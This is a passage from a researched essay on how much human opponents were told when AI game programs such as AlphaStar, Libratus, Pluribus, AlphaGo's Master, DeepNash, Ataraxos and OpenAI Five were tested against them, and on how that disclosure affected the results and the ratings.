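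Gong described the search for AlphaStar's accounts while it was going on. Players posted replays on Reddit of matches they thought they had played against AlphaStar, and commenters settled on three suspected accounts. All three had "barcode" names, made up of capital I's and lower-case l's that look almost identical on screen. Human players also use such names to keep opponents from recognising them, so the names proved nothing. The accounts' records were stronger evidence. Each had played 60 games, and two had won 53 while the third had won 52.

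The replays also showed no *control groups*, the sets of units that human players assign to a key to select them instantly. One Reddit user attributed this to AlphaStar sending its commands through a software interface, which left no trace of such groups. Gong was unsure how reliable this sign was, but it fits Korzekwa's description of a program that gives orders by unit identifier and has no keyboard or mouse. The accounts did have one convincing human habit, wishing their opponents "gl hf" ("good luck, have fun").

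StarCraft matches were hard to keep blind because opponents could examine so much afterwards. CICERO's opponents could not see usernames, but Battle.net displayed each account's record and let players save and share replays. A player could lose a match without suspecting anything and work out the next day that the opponent was AlphaStar. Once they shared the account's name, its later opponents could recognize it as soon as the match began.

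Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge in their methods section that players had compromised AlphaStar's anonymity after 50 games, and that the team stopped the test while AlphaStar's rating was still rising. Each account reached 60 games, so roughly the last ten on each may have been against people who could have known they were playing AlphaStar. For the final version, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts and switched between them regularly.

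### What the failure does to the rating

The middle version's rating is probably too low, mainly because the test ended early. Its three accounts won 158 of 180 games, or 88%. Under the formula Blizzard gave DeepMind, a player who wins that often is about 660 points better than a typical opponent, so AlphaStar was still climbing past weaker players when DeepMind stopped it. The last games could have pushed the rating either way, depending on whether people who recognised AlphaStar exploited its weaknesses or just tried odd things to see what it would do.

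The main result comes from the final version of AlphaStar, which played after DeepMind had changed its procedure. Because the new procedure divided the games among several accounts, no single account built up a record long enough to represent the agent. Vinyals and colleagues therefore estimated each rating themselves from the match results and Blizzard's formula. Their method assumes that conditions stayed the same, which is true only if opponents did not recognise AlphaStar.

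With only thirty games per race, the ratings also have a wide margin of error. If the opponents were of similar strength, the formula gives a 95% margin of roughly 260 points either way for Terran and Zerg, and 300 for Protoss. Changing one Terran or Zerg result from a win to a loss lowers the estimate by about 50 points. Three opponents who recognised AlphaStar and won games they would otherwise have lost could have lowered its rating with one of those races by nearly 150 points. Even then it would have remained far above the ordinary player, but its exact place among the best players is much less certain than a four-digit rating implies.

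Vinyals and colleagues disclose the breach but don't estimate how many of the final version's opponents guessed they were playing AlphaStar. By then players had spent weeks discussing how to spot it, and changing accounts would not hide a style of play they had learned to recognise. Players had exposed the earlier accounts, but nobody seems to have exposed the final ones during the test, and a suspicious player would have had only one short game to act on a guess.

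### Opponents and onlookers

The people who played AlphaStar on the ladder left fewer comments than those who watched. Their clearest reaction was to try to identify it. Players who had agreed to a test in which they would not know their opponent shared their replays on Reddit to work out whether they had faced AlphaStar. Blizzard did not ask them not to in its notice. In Gong's account they seem curious rather than aggrieved, and some of AlphaStar's opponents never realised that they had played it.

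A spectator in the Blizzard forum thread *AlphaStar paper is out* described a game in which the professional Reynor attacked early by putting up a bunker, a small fortified building, and AlphaStar had no sensible response. The spectator didn't say whether Reynor knew he was playing AlphaStar. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, made the more general criticism in Scientific American that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

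MaNa was the most guarded of the three professionals DeepMind quoted in October. He thought the new limits made the games compelling, but said he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses. Diego Schwimer, who plays as Kelazhur, called its style "unimaginably unusual". Both had advised DeepMind, and neither said whether he had played AlphaStar on the ladder.

Onlookers were mostly excited when Blizzard announced the test. On fan forums, people joked about renaming their accounts AlphaStar to frighten opponents, and predicted many reports accusing ordinary players of being bots. One person had opted out because he liked playing against other humans, which the button let him keep doing. He did not object to the secrecy.

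Rating points caused less trouble than one might expect. A fan site joked that AlphaStar had come to steal them, and a participant in *AlphaStar paper is out* guessed that DeepMind had kept the test short to avoid taking places from human players, but was not complaining of having lost points. Another forum user asked whether AlphaStar's games had distorted the statistics that Blizzard uses to keep the three races balanced. AlphaStar played so few games that it can hardly have changed the overall statistics much, although it might have affected the figures for the very top players.

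The sharper criticism came after the paper was published. In the same Blizzard thread, one participant complained that AlphaStar's ratings were based on 25 games per race (it was 30) and called them a "high water mark" that would fall once players knew what they were facing. He saw nothing unfair in letting people study AlphaStar's replays first, since AlphaStar had learned from 971,000 human games. This is a good point, because although AlphaStar had no information about who its opponents were, it had trained on the way people like them played, while they had little or no chance to study it.

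A participant whom others addressed as rabiDrone argued that a bot playing a few hundred games among the tens of thousands played each day is "shielded from being profiled", and that it should have to keep its rating over thousands of games while opponents adapted. Another user pointed out that rabiDrone played under a barcode name and had claimed that it made no difference. He replied that the number of games mattered more than the name, because after enough games people can recognise an opponent by their play alone.

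His objection is partly to DeepMind's deliberate choice to measure AlphaStar against players' usual strategies. He wanted to know how it would do after players had changed them. Before the results were known, Packt Hub quoted a Hacker News commenter who appreciated that anonymity would stop people from learning to exploit the bot. The commenter also hoped that DeepMind would later run a public test without anonymity, to see how AlphaStar's strategies held up "under focused attack".

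## What did the poker professionals know about the programs they faced?

The poker professionals who played Claudico, DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus had agreed to face a program and knew when they were facing it. They could study it, compare notes and adapt their play, which AlphaStar's opponents could do only after correctly guessing that they were facing an AI. But the professionals did not know how the programs worked, and in the longest match they spent nearly three weeks trying to work out why their opponent's play kept changing.

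Researchers measure poker results in thousandths of a *big blind* per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. According to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a player who folded every hand would lose at a rate of 750, and professionals consider a win rate of 50 sizable.

| Trial | Professionals | Hands | Prize money | Program's result per hand |
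|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 4 | 80,000 | $100,000 | lost 92; significant at the 90% level, not at 95% |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 | 44,852 | C$8,750 | won 486, ± 40 (95% interval, adjusted for luck) |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 | 120,000 | $200,000 | won 147; p = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus, one copy against five people | 13 | 10,000 | $50,000 | won 48; standard error 25 |
| Pluribus, five copies against one person | 2 | 10,000 | $6,000 | won 32; standard error 15 |

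### Claudico

Noam Brown, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm built Claudico at Carnegie Mellon and played it against Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh, from 24 April to 8 May 2015. All four specialised in two-player no-limit hold'em. As evidence of their standing, Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, cites a ranking Polk posted on Twitter that put himself first, Kim second and Li third. Ganzfried does not explain how the organisers approached the players, but there were few to choose from at that level.

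The players risked no money of their own. The casino and Microsoft Research donated the prize fund, which guaranteed each player $10,000. The remaining $60,000 was split among the top three players in proportion to how far each finished ahead of the fourth. Li, who did best, earned about $44,700, and Les, who did worst, earned $10,000. Each player therefore had a good reason to try hard but no financial reason to help the others, since a colleague's improvement reduced his own share.

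In the university's announcement of the match, *Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence* (Walters and Watts, 2015), Polk called the outcome hard to predict because "I do not know what I am going to be up against". The players had, however, been able to watch an earlier version, Tartanian7, which had won a competition between programs the year before. They could also read in the announcement that a supercomputer would keep improving Claudico's strategy during the event, so they knew that the program would change but not how. Sandholm repeated that the strategy would keep improving in *Poker Pros Lead at Halfway Point* (Walters and Watts, 2015).

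Knowing that their opponent was a machine affected how the professionals played. Polk expected to put less effort into considering what his opponent thought of him, and during the match he took notes whenever Claudico did something unexpected. Les made a similar point, quoted in Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI*, that a player facing a computer can look for a weak spot and attack it without worrying how ridiculous this looks.

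The professionals noticed that Claudico had a habit of *limping*, which means opening a hand by matching the big blind instead of raising. Les and his colleagues thought that it limped with too many bad hands and so gave away its weakness. Ganzfried, relying partly on the players' analysis, believes that Claudico made money overall from the hands it limped. Both may be right, because limping could be profitable overall and still reveal information about Claudico's hands.

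Another flaw lost Claudico more chips but was harder for its opponents to notice. Claudico had computed its strategy for a limited set of bet sizes. When an opponent bet an amount between two of these sizes, the program treated the bet as one or the other, and from then on it miscounted the pot (the money staked so far). In one hand it had put in close to 10,000 of its 20,000 chips but played as if it had put in about 7,000, and it folded a hand that it should have continued with. Its opponent could see the strange fold but not the miscounted pot that caused it. After the match, Ganzfried went through the log files of two such hands with Polk, who agreed that both folds would have been reasonable if Claudico's pot size had been correct. Polk considered this flaw the program's biggest weakness.

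The developers also changed Claudico by hand during the match. It sometimes bet many times the size of the pot, and *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015) quotes Polk as saying that risking $19,000 to win $700 "just isn't something that a person would do". The developers decided that Claudico was bluffing with the wrong weak hands when it made these bets, and they removed the largest bets from its calculations for the final betting round. But Kim later told Ganzfried that the players had analysed those bets and found that Claudico was profiting from them. Ganzfried does not mention telling the players about the change.

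Even Claudico's developers could not have told the professionals everything about how it played. Its strategy took up about two terabytes, which Brown said was far more than the team could analyse, and the developers were often as puzzled by its play as the professionals were.

The humans finished 732,713 chips ahead, although Les lost to the program. Spice and Watts, writing for the university and the casino, called this a "statistical tie" because the lead was not significant at the usual 95% level. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) puts the result at the edge of statistical significance. "Tie" is generous to the program, which lost at nearly twice the rate that professionals consider sizable, but 80,000 hands were too few to show which side was better.

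### DeepStack

The DeepStack team, at the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, recruited widely and let people play online, whereas Carnegie Mellon had invited a few specialists to a casino. The International Federation of Poker found players through its national member organisations, and anyone who described themselves as a professional when registering could play. Thirty-three players from 17 countries took part between 7 November and 12 December 2016.

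Moravčík and colleagues asked each player to play 3,000 hands within four weeks. Only 11 reached that number, one of them after the deadline, and one player stopped after seven hands. The researchers offered prizes of C$5,000, C$2,500 and C$1,250 to the best three who finished, and mention no fee for anyone else. They ranked players for the prizes using AIVAT, a method that estimates how much of a result came from the cards and from the program's own random choices, and removes it. Dmitry Lesnoy finished his match ahead of DeepStack in chips but came eighth in this ranking.

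The players learned these terms when they registered. Moravčík and colleagues do not say what else they told the players, such as how the program worked, but people who signed up for a research match against DeepStack can hardly have expected a human opponent. Its speed would have removed any doubt. Before the first shared cards appeared, DeepStack typically acted in 0.04 seconds, while the humans took about ten seconds.

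DeepStack did not learn from its opponents or change between sessions, so a patient player could in principle have studied it. But most played too few hands to discover anything, and they were spread across 17 countries with little to gain from a long investigation. DeepStack's winning margin was more than five times Libratus's largest reported lead per hand over a previous program, though this was partly because of who was playing. Against the 11 players who finished, it won by 394 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Its margin against the best of them, Martin Sturc, was 70 ± 119, which is compatible with no advantage. Brown and Sandholm, who built the rival program Libratus, make the fair objection in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the two-player game.

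### Libratus

Carnegie Mellon held its rematch at the same casino from 11 to 30 January 2017. Kim and Les returned, joined by Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they split the remaining $120,000 according to how far each finished ahead of the last-placed player. They were again competing with one another for prize money, but they worked as a team.

After each day's play, the professionals spent hours going over the hands for weaknesses in the program, according to TribLive, a Pittsburgh news site. Halfway through the match, the university released comments from Chou, which Slashdot reprinted in *An AI Is Finally Trouncing The World's Best Poker Players*. Chou said he and his colleagues shared notes and tips daily so that each could attack the weaknesses the others had found. They had "high hopes" for the first couple of days, he said, but then noticed that any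 weakness they found was gone by the next day.

Libratus fixed weaknesses in its strategy overnight. Like Claudico, it had prepared replies to a limited set of bet sizes, and early in a hand it rounded any other bet to a nearby size. Rounding a $101 bet to $100 does little harm, but a $150 bet needs a different reply from a bet of either $100 or $200. At the end of each day, the program counted which bet sizes its four opponents had used most often in the first betting round and measured how far each was from the nearest prepared size. It then chose three sizes that were both common and far from any prepared size, and a supercomputer calculated replies to them overnight. If a calculation had converged well enough by morning, Libratus used the new reply that day. Brown and Sandholm chose three because their computers could handle roughly that many in 24 hours.

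This made teamwork less useful than the players had reason to expect. If one player found a bet size that the program handled badly and the other three adopted it, the group used it more often, which moved it up the list for repair. Sharing a discovery may therefore have made it stop working sooner.

In the last two betting rounds, the players had even less to exploit, because Libratus calculated a new response to the exact bet instead of rounding it. It also randomly raised or lowered its own bet sizes by up to 8% from hand to hand, which forced its opponents to keep adjusting. Sandholm noticed that they became more aggressive early in the hand, no doubt to avoid these later rounds, he said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. If so, they were shifting play towards the part of the game that the overnight repairs covered.

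Libratus won by $1,766,250 in chips and beat each player individually. Brown and Sandholm calculated their p-value as if all 120,000 hands were independent. That is not quite true, because both sides were adapting, but the lead is so large that the result doesn't depend on the exact p-value.

### What the players thought Libratus was doing

The professionals knew only that Libratus would go on computing during the contest. Sandholm kept secret what it was computing until they had finished.

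Chou thought the program was learning from the professionals, and he was largely right, because their bets determined what it repaired. But its repairs were meant to hold against any opponent. Unlike many earlier poker programs, it did not try to model each player's mistakes and exploit them. Brown and Sandholm allow one partial exception. For some repairs, the program assumed that the opponent would use the new bet size, which they admit one could call exploitative. It used the resulting replies only against players who bet that amount most of the time.

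In their paper, Sandholm and Brown describe an algorithm that relied on how often the players used a bet size and how far it was from the prepared ones, not on whether it had won them money. A profitable trick that the players used sparingly might therefore have kept working. Sandholm made the process sound cleverer than it was after the match, when he told the university that an algorithm had analysed the holes that the players had "identified and exploited".

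During the match, SiliconANGLE (2017) reported speculation that the developers were occasionally altering Libratus's behaviour. Allen, in *AI Wipes the Floor with Four Poker Pros*, reports that the players claimed the team was making changes and that the team denied it. The denial fits the published method, in which the program selected its own repairs. But the suspicion was understandable, because Kim and Les had both played Claudico in 2015, when the developers removed its largest bets in the middle of the match. Even without human interference, the version of Libratus that the players met each morning could differ from the one they had studied the night before.

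Ten days in, Kim told Wired that playing Libratus felt like playing someone who was cheating, "like it could see my cards" (*Artificial Intelligence Is About to Conquer Poker, But Not Without Human Help*). He added that he was not accusing it of cheating, only saying how good it was. Libratus did not need to see his cards, because it worked out a reply that took account of every hand he might hold. It also bluffed with a bad hand only some of the time, so Kim could learn little about its cards.

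Knowing how the repairs worked would probably have helped the players to some extent. They could have frequently used three harmless bet sizes that the program covered badly, so that the supercomputer spent its night on those, and saved their best discovery for occasional use. Brown and Sandholm had much less reason to worry about the players learning the strategy itself, because a strategy close to an equilibrium loses little when opponents know it. Sandholm began explaining the method in talks at an AI conference in San Francisco that opened on 4 February, five days after the last hand.

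### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm needed five human opponents at a time for Pluribus, so each day they picked five available volunteers from a pool of 13 professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. Facebook paid the players $0.40 to $1.60 a hand depending on how well they did, with an average of $1.

The professionals played under fixed aliases for all 12 days, so they didn't know which of the other professionals they were facing, but they did know which player was Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm also report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that nobody knew the others' scores during the experiment. The supplement to their paper doesn't specify whether someone pointed out the program's alias or the players saw its name on the screen, but they did not have to work out which player it was. Kotaku Australia called the games "blind" because none of the humans were told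 whom they were playing, but that was true only of their human opponents.

Brown and Sandholm had good reason to hide the players' identities from one another. The pool included all four of Libratus's opponents, who had spent much of January 2017 as a team. In a six-player game, friends who recognise each other can go easy on one another, even without meaning to, which would have made the test unfair to Pluribus. The aliases must also have made it harder for the players to pool notes on the program, though they could still learn for themselves how each alias played over several days.

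Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents. Brown and Sandholm take its fairly steady results over the 12 days as a sign that the humans failed to find exploitable weaknesses. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 13 people shared the five seats and averaged about 3,850 hands each, compared with 30,000 for each of Libratus's opponents. The result itself is also less certain. Brown and Sandholm tested only whether Pluribus was profitable, and found a p-value of 0.028. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that it was losing, would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold.

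In the other format, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. Every opponent was the program, so they had nobody to identify, but neither knew who the other human was or how he was doing. Each received $2,000, and the one who did better received another $2,000. Elias lost 40 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 22, and Ferguson lost 25, with a standard error of 20, so Ferguson's loss was not statistically significant on its own. Brown and Sandholm suggest that he may have limited his loss by folding when a decision was unfamiliar and difficult, though they also mention luck and skill.

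The main research articles on DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus do not mention approval by an ethics board, and neither does Ganzfried's account of Claudico. Readers cannot tell from these articles whether anyone reviewed the trials.

### What the players said afterwards

In 2015, Li accepted that AI would one day overtake the players and was glad that humans were "on top for now". Les was struck by how much Claudico had improved on Tartanian7 in eight months. Polk thought Claudico was a good player but not a top one, and he did not understand some of its moves.

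Libratus surprised them more. Chou admitted that they had underestimated it and called it "a tougher version of us". McAulay also found it tougher than expected, but said that playing it was exciting and that one always learns from a top player. Les agreed, adding that such lessons normally cost a poker player a lot of money, whereas he was not losing any here. Kim lost least and, according to Communications of the ACM, was proud of finishing first among the humans, even though he said that "there may never be a next time". None of them is reported as objecting to having faced a machine. Several of these remarks came through the university's press office, which had little reason to pass on complaints, but the players had been willing to voice suspicions during the match, when they suspected interference with the program.

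The professionals were vaguer about what they had learned. The clearest lessons concern bets that professionals had tended to dismiss. After talking to Polk and Kim, Ganzfried concluded that even the best humans probably use very large bets too little. Pluribus often opened a betting round with a bet after only calling in the previous round, which poker players traditionally consider a mistake. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of Pluribus, Brown said he thought some of its strategies might change how professionals play.

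### The same programs at a commercial table

The five professionals who played against Pluribus knew which player was the program and were paid to face it. People who unknowingly played a program on a commercial poker site would have had neither protection, and any money they lost would have been their own. Operators of these sites treat hidden programs as cheating. Brown and Sandholm, who developed Libratus and Pluribus, withheld the code of both programs because people play poker commercially, and published only outlines of the algorithms. Pluribus would have been the more attractive program to misuse, since its basic strategy would have cost about $144 in rented computing time to produce and it ran on two ordinary processors. Facebook AI calculated that at a dollar a chip, Pluribus would have made about $1,000 an hour against the five professionals.

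## How have other game projects handled disclosure?

The poker professionals knew they were playing a program, while CICERO's opponents found out only after the study. Other developers have used most of the levels of disclosure in between. In one case, DeepMind seems to have told its opponents even less beforehand than Meta did.

### AlphaGo's games as "Master"

In the last days of 2016, a new version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, began beating top professionals on two online servers, Tygem and FoxGo. It played under the account names Magister(P) and Master(P), and its opponents did not know who was behind them. An older version had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol earlier that year.

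Bambusch (2017), in *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo*, a report for the European Go Federation, gives Master(P)'s record as 60 wins and no losses. Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players*, written as the news broke, reports more than 50 games and a possible tie, when the Chinese professional Chen Yaoye lost his connection. The two accounts agree if the 60 excludes the interrupted game. The losers included Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, and Park Jungwhan, South Korea's top player.

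Many players suspected that Master was a program well before DeepMind said anything, because it was previously unknown and had won dozens of fast games in a row with hardly any rest between them. They were less sure whose program it was. AlphaGo was one candidate, but Chinese and South Korean teams had said they were working on Go programs too. International Business Times' *AlphaGo, AI Designed To Play Board Game Go, Secretly Played* reports that other guesses in an online forum included Lee Sedol and a thousand-year-old ghost from a Japanese comic. After losing to Master, the Chinese professional Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) to any human who could beat it, which suggests he already took it for a machine.

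Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, confirmed on Twitter on 4 January 2017 that Master was AlphaGo. He called the games unofficial and said their purpose was "to check that it's working as well as we hoped", as quoted in American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017). SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that he also thanked everyone who had played the two accounts. Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher, had revealed in the server's chat after the 59th win that he was operating the account, so the last opponent may have known beforehand. For the others, the public announcement served as the debriefing. Scientific American mentions no earlier notice to players or opt-in.

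The professionals responded mainly to how well AlphaGo had played. Gu Li wrote that it had "completely subverted the control and judgment of us Go players", according to Fortune (2017). In a more hopeful remark quoted by 9to5Google, he said that humans and AI would together "soon uncover the deeper mysteries of Go". Ali Jabarin said he met Ke Jie after Ke lost and found him "a bit shocked" and repeating that the program was too strong. The British player Niall Cardin was pleased to have so many new games to study, since AlphaGo had played only about a dozen in public until then. None of these players is quoted as objecting to the secrecy, but journalists were writing about a startling run of wins and may not have asked.

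The secrecy probably made little difference to the result, because players who suspected a machine still could not beat it. The fast pace may have mattered more. Rémi Coulom, who develops Go programs, told Scientific American that quick games favour the computer, though he expected AlphaGo to do well in slow ones too. Secrecy also meant that if Master had lost badly, DeepMind could have closed the accounts without anyone learning that AlphaGo had failed. Nothing suggests that it ever did this, but a test that a developer announces only after success is weaker evidence than one announced beforehand.

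Master also shows how hard it is to keep a very strong program anonymous, since a player who beats every leading professional stands out even more than AlphaStar's accounts did.

### What did DeepNash's opponents know?

In April 2022, DeepMind tested another program, DeepNash, on Gravon, a public website where people play Stratego for a ranking. Stratego is a board game in which two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each and try to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights, so players bluff about which pieces are strong.

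In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) report that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon in two weeks. This put it third in the site's rankings both for 2022 and for all time since 2002. They write that they ran the evaluation "with the consent of Thorsten Jungblut", Gravon's owner, and thank him for letting them use matches from the site as illustrations. Their description of the evaluation does not mention telling the players or asking for their consent.

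Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) fill this gap in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. They write that DeepNash's opponents did not know that they were playing a bot, that an official evaluation was taking place, or that DeepNash played a fixed strategy, which would have let them safely attack the same weakness in game after game. The team had built a rival Stratego program and had an interest in showing that the earlier test was easy. But they had been in touch with DeepNash's corresponding author, at least about its training, and Perolat and colleagues report nothing that contradicts them. Sokota and colleagues also cite Gravon's statistics for what appears to have been DeepNash's account, "starship", a name that did not suggest a program.

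If this account is right, the site's owner agreed to the test, but the players did not opt in and did not know they were playing an AI. CICERO's opponents were in much the same position, although DeepNash, unlike CICERO, did not talk to its opponents. Players who followed the news could learn about the test from the research paper in June or from Google DeepMind (2022), which announced the ranking in December.

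DeepMind did consider what DeepNash was like to play against. The program tended to move a piece back and forth to threaten the same weaker piece repeatedly. Perolat and colleagues call this annoying for human opponents and note that some cases could count as unsporting under the rules of the International Stratego Federation. They limited the behavior, which had also kept DeepNash from winning some games. The change may also have made DeepNash less conspicuous, though they do not give that as a reason.

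DeepNash's rating from the blind test is hard to interpret. Perolat and colleagues describe Gravon as by far the largest online platform for Stratego, with some of the strongest players. Sokota and colleagues reply that most players had left by then and that the final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. Third place in so small a group is a modest achievement. In 2023, people played DeepNash in an open demonstration at the Stratego World Championship. It won 19 games and lost 9, and its wins included games against most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. Its win rate was 68%, down from 84% in the blind test. Stronger opponents alone could explain that drop, so the two results do not show how much it mattered that the players knew they were facing an AI.

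### Rooms and labels

Some sites have standing rules for programs, so developers don't have to decide alone what to tell people. Tenhou, the most popular online platform for Japanese mahjong, a four-player game in which players keep most of their tiles hidden, sets its rules by room. According to *Suphx* (2020), the paper on Microsoft's mahjong program of the same name, Tenhou's expert room accepts people ranked 4 dan or higher as well as programs. Its phoenix room accepts only people ranked 7 dan or higher.

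The rule gives players general notice that programs may play in the expert room. Those who want only human opponents can play in the phoenix room instead, if they are good enough to get in. Players cannot learn from the rule alone whether any of the other three at their table is a program.

Suphx played more than 5,000 games in the expert room, far more than AlphaStar played on the StarCraft ladder. Its highest rank was 10 dan, and its "stable rank", an estimate of the level it would hold over many games, was 8.74 dan. The Microsoft team sampled games that leading human players had played in the same room and found that those who had also reached 10 dan had lower stable ranks than Suphx. A site that openly allows programs can therefore still provide a useful rating, and a fairly precise one if the program plays many games. The main drawback was that Suphx could not enter the phoenix room,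 where it would have faced strong players at every table.

Other developers have since used Tenhou in the same way. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that Dwango Media Village's NAGA and Tencent's LuckyJ have both reached 10 dan there.

Developers who want a program to play on the chess site Lichess use a special kind of account, which Lichess marks with a BOT tag and includes in a public list. Anyone paired with such an account can see before the first move that the opponent is a program.

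The tag also separates legitimate use of a computer from cheating, because it lets the other player know. A person who secretly takes advice from a chess program can lose their account, but they may use the same program openly on a bot account. When Lichess announced the scheme, it applied the ban on hidden assistance to games against bots too, but allowed assistance in casual games if the opponent explicitly agrees.

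Bots on Lichess have ratings, and users worried that strong engines would distort everyone else's. Lichess expected no visible effect on the overall distribution of ratings as long as fewer than one new account in a thousand was a bot. Chessiverse, a company that offers computer opponents with different strengths and styles, put four of its bots on Lichess, waited for their ratings to settle and used those ratings as reference points for all its other bots. It had trouble with ratings from its own site because some customers took games against bots seriously and others tried wild sacrifices for fun. However, the bots earned their Lichess ratings partly against other bots, and the ratings do not measure how well a program would do against people who thought it was human.

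PlayStrategy, a site for several board games, lets bots play rated games but bars them from the lobby and the pools through which people find opponents. Bots also do not appear on its leaderboards. Apart from a few tournaments set up by the site, a person plays a bot only if one of them sends a challenge and the other accepts it. This is stricter than AlphaStar's opt-in, where one click covered every match that followed.

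### OpenAI Five against all comers

OpenAI looked for weaknesses in its program OpenAI Five through public matches in which the human players knew they were facing an AI. The program played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, and controlled all five characters on its side. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 at a live event in San Francisco (Landi, 2019, *AI beats e-sports world champions for the first time*). A few days later OpenAI let anyone play against it.

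The event, called OpenAI Five Arena, ran from 18 to 21 April. OpenAI described it as a public experiment and asked people to register so that it could provide enough servers. It knew that clever strategies could beat an earlier one-on-one bot, and it invited the public to help find out whether they could also beat OpenAI Five. OpenAI therefore wanted people to experiment, whereas DeepMind wanted AlphaStar's opponents to play as they normally would.

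OpenAI Five won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). People also played on the same side as the program in 35,466 games. In all, 30,937 people took part.

OpenAI Five's wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, according to Packt Hub. People who join out of curiosity, with nothing at stake, may leave as soon as a game goes badly. Without those games, OpenAI Five still won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

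The 42 losses are more informative than the average. One team won 10 of those games, and Engadget reports that three other teams won three games in a row. GamesBeat gives a win rate of 24% for human teams that won at least once. That figure overstates how well human teams did because it excludes those that never won, but a few teams had evidently found ways of playing that worked repeatedly. A blind test with a few dozen games could easily have missed this.

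The Arena measured how OpenAI Five did against whoever turned up, and their skill varied enormously, so it did not produce a rating like AlphaStar's. It was still enough for OpenAI's purpose, because a team that finds a weakness proves that the weakness exists, whatever the team's ranking.

### An informed champion at Stratego

Sokota and colleagues told their opponent more than most developers have. In 2025 they tested their Stratego program, Ataraxos, in 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. He knew he was playing a program, and they told him that it would not adapt to his play. Unlike Libratus's opponents, Niemeijer could expect any weakness he found to remain in the next game.

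The team spread the games over three weeks so that the human player could rest and prepare. They paid him $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The games took place on Strategus, the main website for competitive online Stratego, with its administrator's permission. The team later published the records.

Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1, so Niemeijer earned $1,300. If a draw counts as half a win, the program scored 85%. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had earlier helped DeepMind with DeepNash, said Ataraxos had a large handicap because only the human could adapt. The disclosure makes the result more convincing because Niemeijer lost heavily despite having good reason to search for the program's weaknesses. DeepNash's opponents on Gravon had no such reason.

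Twenty games against one person cannot rule out a weakness that someone else might find. At the World Championship in August 2025, the team let anyone attending play Ataraxos, and it won 38 of 40 games. They also tested a version for Barrage Stratego, a faster variant with eight pieces a side, against three of the four top-ranked players. These players also learned beforehand that the program would not adapt and how the team would score the games.

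Niemeijer came closest in Barrage, losing his first 50-game series by 21 wins to 26, with 3 draws, to a version that chose its moves without looking ahead. He then played 50 games against a version that did look ahead. It arranged its pieces in the same way, so he already knew a good deal about it, but he still lost by 14 wins to 31, with 5 draws.

Players who knew they were playing an AI could also describe its play frankly. They told the team that Ataraxos seemed unnaturally lucky, and that it stalled and pestered its opponent when it was behind, which some people consider rude. DeepMind had suppressed similar behavior in DeepNash, whose opponents apparently thought they were playing a person.

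Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to such tests. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash would have cost at least $3 million to train at 2025 prices, and that Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Many more people could now put a very strong program on a public site, so the site's rules on programs matter more than they did when only a large company could build one.

### Plans for agents in EVE Online

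When language models play only one another in a public arena, there is no human opponent to inform. Google DeepMind's latest games project, which involves the space game EVE Online, may eventually bring AI agents into contact with very large numbers of people. Thousands of EVE players share a single world that has run continuously since 2003. They trade, form alliances, negotiate and fight wars, and their gains and losses have lasting consequences.

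In May 2026, The Decoder's *Google Deepmind takes a stake in EVE Online studio* reported that DeepMind was acquiring a minority stake in EVE Online's developer, now called Fenris Creations. DeepMind was running an offline copy of the game on a local server to study planning, memory and continuous learning. The research did not involve Tranquility, the server on which people play.

In August, *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) set out the later stages. After the offline work, DeepMind plans to study how humans and agents can coexist in EVE Frontier, a related game whose rules players can extend with their own programs. It would consider bringing agents into EVE Online itself or the shooting game EVE Vanguard "only when capabilities are mature", to enrich human play. Hilmar Pétursson, the head of Fenris, said the partnership would help people understand coexistence with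 AI in a virtual world before they face the same questions in real life.

Ataraxos's opponents knew they were playing an AI, and the EVE research began away from live players, so neither project has repeated CICERO's practice of not telling opponents about the AI. EVE Online already has one AI system, but it is a helper for new players. It uses Google's Gemini models to give advice drawn from questions and answers in the game's help channel.

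Moufarek and Bolton do not say what players in EVE Frontier will learn about the agents, such as whether they will get only general notice or see a label on each agent, like the BOT tag on Lichess. The choice will matter more there than in Go or Stratego, because players in the EVE games depend on allies and trading partners, as they do in Diplomacy. If agents stayed in the game for months, a debriefing would also come much later than it did for CICERO's opponents, and by then a player might have been allied with an agent for a long time.

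## Does knowing that an opponent is a machine change the result?

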